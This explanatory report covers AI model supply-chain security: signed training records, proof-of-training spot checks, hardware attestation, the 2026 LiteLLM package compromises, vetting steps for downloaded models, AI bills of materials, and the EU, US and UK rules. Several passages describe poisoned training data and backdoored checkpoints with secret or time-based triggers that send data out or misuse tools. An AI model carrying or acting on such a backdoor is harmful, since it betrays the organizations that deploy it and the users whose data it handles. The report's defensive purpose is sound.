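| 0 | None | Users have only the publisher's description |
| 1 | A record of how the files were made | The researcher could have made mistakes or lied |
| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | The researcher can't simply write a false one afterward |
| 3 | The platform also isolates each run and protects its signing key | The researcher's own training code can't forge the record |

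Even level 3 doesn't require anyone to inspect the data. The platform would correctly record the hash of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents. But if someone later found the poison, the records would show which models had been trained on that dataset. Google (2025) expects records like these to automate much of the response to a compromise. They would also be better evidence of a model's ancestry than Hugging Face's `base_model` field.

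Thariq and Ekanayake built a program that adds signed records to Argo Workflows, which companies use for multi-step jobs, including machine learning. The program monitors each job from outside, identifies the files the job produces and attaches a signed statement to them. This approach is useful for training because the record doesn't come from the job itself. But the program is a proof of concept for software, and the researchers tested it mainly by running jobs by hand. A large training run lasts weeks, and engineers may restart it from an earlier checkpoint or change its settings. An accurate record would have to include every restart and change.

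Sigstore still described trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step when it announced version 1.0 of the signing tool. Sharif has proposed signed records that would run from the training data through quantization to a model's individual answers. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and is not a standard.

### Why repeating the run doesn't settle it

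Repeating the training and comparing the weights usually can't confirm a record of how a model was made. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs usually end with different weights, even when both follow the record. One reason is that the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 disappears in rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips divide long sums among many small processors, and the order in which the partial results arrive can vary.

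Developers can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. This often slows training, and it may not give the same result on different chips or with different software. Repeating the run would also cost about $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 model.

Proof-of-training proposals let a checker verify a training run without repeating all of it. The developer saves many checkpoints and records the data used between them. The checker picks a few of these stretches at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each with the recorded data, and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Because each stretch is short, rounding differences have little time to build up.

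Suppose Ai2 divided its run into 1,000 equal stretches. Repeating ten of them would cost a checker about $27,500. If the developer had used undeclared data in 50 stretches, the checker would have about a 40% chance of catching it. With only one such stretch, the chance would be 1%, and the checker would have to repeat half the run to have a 50% chance. Liu and Tsai likewise say that spot checks of quantized files must be more numerous when tampering is rarer.

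The checker also has to allow for small rounding differences, and a developer might hide deliberate changes within that allowance, as an uploader can with a quantized copy.

### Evidence from the hardware

Hardware-backed attestation can provide evidence of how a model was made without anyone repeating the training. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps other programs from reading or changing what runs inside it. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. If that program also hashes the training data and the finished weights, the signed report can link the program, data and weights.

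Gan and Ghodsi note that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this kind of protection. The H100s that trained Olmo 3 are Hopper chips, so many data centers already have the hardware to attempt it. The research system Atlas uses protected environments on ordinary processors to record the steps in a model's development and puts the records in a public log.

This requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the people who wrote the training program instead of the developer. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false reports. For a large training run, every machine that handles the data or weights has to be part of the protected system, or someone could alter them on an unprotected machine.

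The chip also can't verify the quality of its inputs. If a developer downloaded LAION-400M after an attacker bought some of its expired domains, the chip would still sign an accurate report of the training, even though the data included the attacker's images.

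## The LiteLLM compromise and how organizations vet what they download

A company that has checked a model's signature still has to run the model with software written by other people. A common choice is LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. It can also run as a proxy server that handles all of an organization's model requests. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week, often on machines that hold keys for several AI providers.

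On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

### From a security scanner to PyPI

The attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically on their code. The group had taken over Trivy's release process five days earlier. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group pushed malicious code to 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. Projects that requested an older version by its tag could therefore get the malicious code instead.

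LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in their build pipeline, the series of automated jobs that tests and publishes each new version:

- The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version.
- All the jobs shared one environment, so the scanner could read passwords meant for the publishing job.
- Those passwords were permanent, so they still worked after the theft.

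Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attack or made it much harder. The attackers got LiteLLM's PyPI credentials and uploaded their own files directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

### What the bad versions did

Version 1.82.7 hid malware in LiteLLM's proxy server, where it ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, added a `.pth` file. Python reads such files every time it starts and can run code in them, so the malware ran even when the user started a Python program that didn't use LiteLLM.

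FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, describes it in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM didn't own. On a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to read every stored secret and install a backdoor on every machine.

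The malware in LiteLLM was discovered because of a bug. Its `.pth` file started a second Python process to steal data, but that process also read the `.pth` file and started another, and so on until the machine crashed. This happened to a FutureSearch engineer who hadn't knowingly installed LiteLLM. A plugin for the coding tool Cursor had installed it.

### How many people were exposed

Sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than two and a half hours:

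| Source | Time available | Downloads of the bad versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are probably the best, because PyPI blocked the packages. It received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, but in the other two accounts the packages were already gone by then. The shorter period also doesn't fit PyPI's download count, because it would mean about 2,600 downloads a minute, when all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700. FutureSearch's count is lower at least partly because it covers only 46 minutes.

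Both counts include repeated automated downloads, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy, so neither count is the number of victims. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it pinned its dependencies.

The largest figures come from the security company CloudSEK, which estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organizations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, or over three pipelines for every download PyPI counted. Pipelines can share a saved copy of a package, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), CloudSEK describes the figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification.

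At least one victim of the LiteLLM compromise, Mercor, has confirmed a breach, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported that Meta had paused its work with the company and that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data.

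Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP in August, as Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, reported.

### The second compromise

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their pipeline after March, with isolated jobs and stricter controls on releases. On October 21, that pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, in LiteLLM's words.

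*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

The compromised version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the account owners' expense. By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

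The official container image did not protect users this time, because the pipeline had published malicious images too. Those who had pinned an earlier version were still safe.

### AI developers are users too

Developers of AI models and tools depend on packages like LiteLLM as much as their customers do. In December 2022, PyTorch (2022) warned people who had installed its nightly builds, the test versions it releases daily. The builds required a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own download site. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and Python's installer downloaded that package instead of PyTorch's. If a program loaded the malicious package, the package sent login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder to an outside server. PyTorch renamed its package and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

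Two years later, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for running YOLO models. They tampered with the build cache, files that GitHub's build system reuses between runs, so the official pipeline produced malicious releases. They then published more with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that investigators could tell the two rounds apart because only the first round's releases had signed records of how the pipeline built them. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) found that the malware mined cryptocurrency and was available for more than 12 hours.

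OpenAI confirmed two incidents in the spring of 2026. In one, on March 31, the automated job that signs its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library. The job had access to the certificate that Macs use to recognize OpenAI's software. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't steal the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway and required Mac users to update their apps. The compromise happened because the job used a tag that could change instead of a fixed commit hash, and accepted new packages as soon as they were released.

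In May, malicious TanStack packages, also for JavaScript, infected two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited set of credentials from code repositories that also held signing certificates. OpenAI replaced certificates again and found no evidence in either case that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. In the same campaign, attackers also published a malicious version of mistralai, the French developer Mistral AI's Python package.

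None of these companies reported altered model weights.

### What carries over from software attacks

TeamPCP's attacks enabled further attacks. Its worm, Shai-Hulud, stole developers' credentials, used them to add malicious code to packages those developers maintained, and stole more credentials from people who installed the packages. It spread largely through npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages. A worm that spread through models could use stolen Hugging Face write tokens in the same way.

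PyPI recommends replacing permanent tokens with Trusted Publishers, which issues a short-lived credential to one approved build process. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack, and it would at least have blocked the publishing method the attackers used. But Ultralytics was already using Trusted Publishers when it was attacked, and *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group hijacked short-lived tokens in the TanStack attack. Publishers also have to revoke old keys, which would have prevented the second round of the Ultralytics attack and LiteLLM's October compromise.

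Building and publishing should happen in separate environments. The SolarWinds intruders altered a build system whose output the company then signed, and LiteLLM's scanner could read the publishing passwords. A model maker therefore shouldn't keep the token that publishes finished models on a machine that converts checkpoints or opens strangers' datasets.

Users can protect themselves by pinning versions and waiting before they install new ones. PyPI suggests waiting three days, which would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks because the malicious versions were removed within hours. It wouldn't have protected everyone who installed PyTorch's nightly builds, because the fake torchtriton package was available for about five days. Waiting also works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime, as an engineer did in March after their machine crashed.

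Old versions have their own risks. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had been verified. But 1.82.6 had a flaw in the proxy that could expose stored keys. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in 1.83.7, and attackers began exploiting it within 36 hours of its disclosure (SC Media, *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*). Someone who stayed on 1.82.6, or who delayed every update by three days, could have been exposed. Some update tools therefore skip the waiting period for security fixes.

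LiteLLM now plans to send fixes for the worst flaws to organizations privately before publishing them, because attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into an attack.

### Where models differ

PyPI advises software projects not to accept binary files from contributors, because the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, was hidden in one. Model publishers can't follow this advice, because a model's weights are a huge binary file.

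Software is also easier to repair than a model. After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers compared their previous 20 releases on PyPI with the source code and found that all matched. They published a clean version six days after the attack. A suspect checkpoint has no source code to compare it with, and more training might suppress a backdoor without removing it. The dependable remedy is to replace the checkpoint with one that predates the problem, or with a different model. A company using the checkpoint then also has to replace every fine-tuned or quantized copy made from it and test its products again.

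Waiting a few days before using a new release also helps less with models than with software. People notice stolen passwords and crashed machines, but a backdoor with a secret trigger could go undetected for years.

### Admitting a third-party model

An organization can still catch many of the attacks on models before they reach its products. No single check is enough, but eight steps in this order cover most of the known cases:

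| Step | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the source | Look-alikes such as the fake qwen2-tiny | Staff have to check publishers, and developers have to wait |
| 2. Copy one revision to an internal registry | Takeovers of deleted accounts, and later changes like Mir2k's new templates | Storage, and no automatic fixes |
| 3. Allow only data-only formats | Pickle files and Python files that run code | Some models need converting, and others are unusable |
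| 4. Scan the files | Known malware, and programs attached to GGUF files | False alarms |
| 5. Load the model on an isolated machine | Theft of passwords and keys | A separate machine, often with its own graphics chip |
| 6. Test its behavior | Broken copies, and backdoors with guessable triggers | Staff and computing time for every new version |
| 7. Record what was approved and where it runs | Nothing directly, but it speeds up the response to an attack | Someone has to keep the record current |
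| 8. Monitor the model in use | Backdoors that send data out or misuse tools | Continuing work, and more false alarms |

Suppose a company wants Ai2's small Olmo chat model. A reviewer finds the account name through Ai2's own website. The company downloads the model at a fixed commit hash, checks the file hashes and any signature, and stores the files in its own registry. Developers' machines should be able to get models only from that registry, or people in a hurry will bypass these checks.

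Copying comes before scanning so that the company scans exactly the files it will use.

The format rule has to cover everything in the repository, not only the weights. The company should reject any Python files or review them as software, and someone should read the chat template.

Scanners miss some attacks and can themselves be dangerous, as Trivy was for LiteLLM's developers. The company should run its scanner at a pinned version on a machine that has no credentials.

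The isolated machine should have no outbound access, even to Hugging Face, because the fake Llama model sent its stolen data there. If the model will work as an agent, testers can give it fake passwords and see whether it tries to send them anywhere.

Testers should use the exact model file, template and settings that the product will use. They can compare the model's scores with the maker's, try questions from the company's field and move the system date forward to look for time-based triggers. Testers can still miss a secret trigger, so the finished product should have only the permissions it needs.

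LiteLLM's response in March shows why records matter. The company shared scripts that searched the logs of every automated job in an organization for the two compromised versions. An organization with a record of the versions each product used could have checked that instead. For a model, the record should include the commit hash, the test results, and every product and derived model that depends on it.

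A company has to monitor news about the original repository as well as the model's own activity. If Hugging Face removes a malicious model, the company's private copy keeps working, and nothing in the product will show that anything is wrong.

Doing all this for every casual experiment would be excessive. A small team could try out models on an isolated machine with no real data and save the full process for models that will handle customers' information or act as agents. If the team can take only one precaution, isolation is a good choice because it limits the damage from malicious code that the other checks have missed, though it doesn't protect against false answers.

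### How many organizations do this

There seems to be no reliable survey of how many organizations vet models this way. The LiteLLM attack gives some evidence about a much simpler habit, pinning software versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the attack fetched the newest version. PyPI compared the downloads with an average for the whole week, so the estimate may be too high if weekday mornings are busier than average. The estimate also counts installs rather than organizations, and one badly configured build system can account for thousands of installs.

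FutureSearch looked at the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted a malicious version. For example, a package that specifies `litellm>=1.80` accepts any later release, while `litellm==1.80.0` accepts only one. Allowing a range isn't necessarily careless, because packages often need it to work alongside others, and the people who install them can still pin exact versions in a lock file.

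Even a company that has chosen the right controls may take a while to apply them everywhere. OpenAI began speeding up its rollout of a minimum age for new packages after the Axios incident. When the TanStack attack came in May, the two infected computers didn't have the setting yet.

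## AI bills of materials and the rules that ask for them

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a standard, machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets, so that if one proves to be bad, people can find which systems contain it. Records of what each product contains would have sped up the response to the LiteLLM attack.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, published recommended minimum contents for AI bills of materials in May. They cover the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance measures.

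### A worked entry

Suppose a furniture store runs a chatbot for its customers. A contractor fine-tuned Ai2's small Olmo chat model on the store's old customer chats, and the store quantized the result to run on its own server. The main entries might look like this (the store, the contractor and all the commits and hashes are fictional):

| | Model the chatbot runs | Fine-tuned model | Original model |
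|---|---|---|---|
| Name | sofabot-Q4_K_M | sofabot-7b | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
| Producer | The store | The contractor | Ai2 |
| Source | The store's own registry | contractor/sofabot-7b | allenai/Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
| Revision | Build 12 | Commit 81c4e07 | Commit 5d20b9e |
| Hash of weights | a41f09d2… | 7be3c650… | e90d1744… |
| Dataset | Calibration text | chats-2025 | Ai2's published training data |
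| License | Internal use | Contract with the store | Apache 2.0 |
| Parent model | sofabot-7b, commit 81c4e07 | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, commit 5d20b9e | Olmo 3 7B base model |

Suppose the contractor discovers that someone slipped poisoned examples into chats-2025. The store searches its records for that dataset and finds sofabot-7b. It then searches for models whose parent is sofabot-7b and finds the quantized copy. Finally, it searches for products that run the copy.

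Searching for the fine-tuned model's hash would not have found the quantized copy, because quantizing changed the bytes. Only the parent entry connects the two. The G7 guidance puts a model's lineage in its description, next to its capabilities and limitations. If the publisher writes the lineage there as prose, a program may not find it. The guidance also lets publishers record that one component derives from another, and such a record is much easier to search.

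The store should also list the chat template and its hash, since a hash of the weights alone doesn't cover the template. None of the G7 entries is specifically for templates. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency's general software guidance, lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

The two common formats are CycloneDX, from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software. CycloneDX added machine learning in 2023, and SPDX followed in 2024 with the AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0. (The ISO standard for SPDX dates from 2021, so it doesn't include these profiles.)

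| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type `machine-learning-model` | An `AIPackage` |
| Facts about the model | A model card inside the component | Separate properties, such as `hyperparameter` and `safetyRiskAssessment` |
| Dataset | A component of type `data`, or an entry in the model card | A `DatasetPackage`, with properties such as `knownBias` and `datasetSize` |
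| Link from model to data | The model card lists the datasets | A `trainedOn` relationship |
| Link to parent model | A `pedigree` section that lists ancestors | A `descendantOf` relationship |

CycloneDX keeps most of the facts about a model in one place, which suits a publisher who already has a model card. SPDX describes data in more detail, and its relationships make it easy to find the models trained on a given dataset. A CycloneDX model card can also point to a shared dataset entry, so either format would work for the furniture store. CISA advises organizations to accept any widely used format.

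### What records from hub pages leave out

OWASP also has a tool that reads a model's page on Hugging Face and writes a CycloneDX record from it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran it on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scores each record's completeness out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no record scored above 68.7.

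| Entry | Share of records that had it |
|---|---|
| License | 73% |
| Link to a code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average score is a poor guide to how useful the records are. Every model got 20 points for fields the tool fills in itself, such as the record's serial number, and some of the zeros are probably caused by the tool. Many model cards have a section on intended use, so a zero for that field in all 97,940 records suggests that the tool never extracts it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect the results.

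The measured entries don't include a parent model or a file hash, the two that matter most for tracing a bad model. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were GGUF copies, the kind that Liu and Tsai found too poorly documented to rebuild exactly, so a high score doesn't mean anyone can check where a copy came from.

The gap in the dataset entries is serious because 61% of records list no datasets. According to CISA, a company should be able to conclude that a newly discovered flaw doesn't affect it if its SBOM doesn't list the faulty component, but it can't draw that conclusion about datasets when most records omit them. If each of the three models in the store's chain had a 39% chance of naming its data, independently of the others, the store would have this information for all three only 6% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because models with one kind of documentation tend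 to have others. Datasets were listed for 65% of the models with a linked paper, compared with 35% of the rest.

### Why a listed fact is only a claim

A record made from a hub page repeats what the uploader wrote. When Hugging Face displayed the Olmo mirror as a fine-tuned model, a record made from that page could have repeated the mistake. An attacker can also fill in every entry. The publisher of the fake qwen2-tiny could have named Alibaba as the producer and listed a plausible dataset, and the record would have looked better than most.

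Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a signed statement can still be false or incomplete. CISA also treats accuracy separately from the signature.

The store can verify some entries more fully than others. It can compute the hashes itself, compare the original model with Ai2's repository at the listed commit, and repeat its own quantization. It can also compare weights to get good evidence that sofabot-7b came from Olmo. But it can't tell from the weights whether the contractor used chats-2025 and nothing else. For that it needs the contractor's word, or a signed record that the training platform made during the run.

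An AI bill of materials can at least show where information is missing. CISA wants authors to state whether a missing fact is unknown or deliberately withheld. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes a tool called kBs-aibom that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. Koch also warns against treating a complete list as proof that the system meets a requirement, and even an accurate list can include a compromised component.

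### The rules in December 2026

Few of the current rules are binding, and the binding ones say little about specific checks on a downloaded model:

| Rule | Status | Who should do what, and when | Would it have required a check that stops a malicious model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, not yet applicable | Makers document their systems and protect them against poisoning, from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Probably, but only for these systems |
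| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law, applicable since August 2, 2025 | Model makers document their models, with exemptions for many open ones | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law, fully applicable from December 11, 2027 | Manufacturers keep an SBOM and take care with outside components | Possibly for code, less clearly for weights |
| US procurement memo | Binding on federal agencies since January 2026 | Agencies keep an inventory and choose their own security rules | No |
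| NIST, CISA and NSA guidance | Voluntary | Organizations check models and keep records, with no deadline | Recommends checks |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Developers publish hashes and users test models, with no deadline | Recommends checks |
| G7 and BSI work on AI records | Voluntary | Developers and users keep AI bills of materials, with no deadline | No |

### European Union law

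The AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The maker has to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep that documentation for ten years. Small companies can use a simplified form. The maker also has to protect the system against outsiders who try to change its behavior. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components.

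That last duty comes closest to requiring a check. Suppose a company sells dental software that downloads DentalAI/toothfAIry, the fictional model from the account takeover. The software would probably count as high-risk because it helps diagnose patients. If the company downloaded whatever was at that address without pinning a version or testing the model, it would have trouble showing it had taken measures against a poisoned model. But the law lets the company choose the measures. It also wouldn't apply to someone who downloaded the fake Llama model to summarize office documents.

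These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for products that other EU safety laws already cover.

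CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on what information, technical access and help to provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the European Commission's *Recital 89* excludes general-purpose models from this exemption. The exemption would cover a small open image classifier but not Olmo. The requirement seems hard to apply to Olmo in practice, because Ai2 doesn't know most of the people who download it and can't sign an agreement with each of them.

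The Act does not cover complete AI systems released under an open-source license unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. General-purpose models have separate rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Omnibus did not postpone them. Makers of these models must document training and testing and provide information to companies that build on the models. Makers of open models are exempt from this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. They must still publish a summary of the training content, but it won't show whether someone planted 250 documents in the training data.

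The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most commercial software. Manufacturers have to put an SBOM in their technical documentation, covering at least the components the product uses directly, but they don't have to publish it. They also have to make sure outside components, including open-source ones, don't undermine the product's security. A company that shipped a malicious pickle file would probably have breached this duty. It is less clear whether shipping weights with a backdoor would breach it, because the law defines software as computer code.

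### American procurement and guidance

The US loosened its rules in January 2026. Federal agencies previously had to get software producers to state that they followed secure development practices (Wiley, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). The White House budget director canceled that policy in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may require an SBOM in their contracts, but don't have to. Apart from the bans on Chinese models, an agency can therefore largely decide for itself how to vet an open model.

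The memo refers agencies to the Secure Software Development Framework, from the standards agency NIST. A 2024 companion for generative AI, SP 800-218A, recommends verifying the integrity and origin of outside models and scanning them for malicious content before use. More recent guidance on SBOMs, which CISA co-wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from many other countries, applies to AI software but adds no entries for models or datasets.

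The most practical guidance is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a joint document from March 2026 that the NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also endorsed. It tells organizations to require an AI bill of materials, use formats that can't run code, check hashes and signatures, scan models and keep a registry of approved versions. An organization that followed all of this would have avoided most of the attacks that ran code on users' machines.

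NCSC-NZ also suggests that users could build a model from its published components and check the result against a checksum. This is less realistic, because a retrained model rarely matches the original's checksum.

### The UK code, ETSI and the G7

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. It asks developers to publish hashes of their model files and organizations to repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Companies don't have to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires it.

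Repeating a model's evaluations is a good way to find broken or tampered weights, but it requires loading the model, so scanning and isolation have to come first.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its Italian counterpart led the G7's work on AI bills of materials. The group first published a general concept, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and then a detailed list of entries in May 2026. BSI has a separate technical guideline for ordinary software bills of materials. The G7 list is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

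### Should records be mandatory?

The best argument for mandatory records is that the people who know the facts usually aren't the ones who need them. The contractor could record the dataset and parent model of sofabot-7b in a few minutes, but without that record the store may never be able to find out. A missing entry also affects everyone who later builds on the model, and publishers have little reason to consider strangers two or three steps away. The 39% figure for datasets gives some idea of what happens when records are voluntary.

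The most common objection is that these records take too much work. Vought called the old American policy "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. CISA expects a new record for every version of a product, which is a lot of work to do by hand. Software can do most of it, but a tool that reads a hub page can find only what the publisher wrote there. It is better to create the record during training, when the program can log each file it reads. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that does this and signs the result.

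Developers may also want to keep their training data secret from competitors or from copyright holders who might sue. CISA's guidance allows authors to withhold facts if they say they are doing so, and to share records only with customers. A developer could list just the hash of each dataset, which reveals almost nothing about the contents. If someone published the hash of a poisoned dataset, customers could then check the list for it. This works only for exact copies, and most developers filter or combine datasets before training.

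The strongest objection is the one about paperwork. A record would not have stopped any of the attacks on people who downloaded models, because attackers can falsify it and even an accurate one does not stop a password stealer from running. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself writes that a record is not enough without tools such as vulnerability scanners. But the objection applies more to forms that nobody can check than to records in general. Anyone with the file can check it against a recorded hash, whereas a producer's promise to follow good practices is hard to test from outside.

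A law could therefore require only a few entries that companies can mostly check (source, commit, hash and parent model) and require companies to do so before they use the model. The law would have to apply to companies that put models into products, since an anonymous uploader will ignore it. The furniture store would then have to record four entries for each of three models, compare hashes for each download, and compare sofabot-7b's weights with Olmo's.
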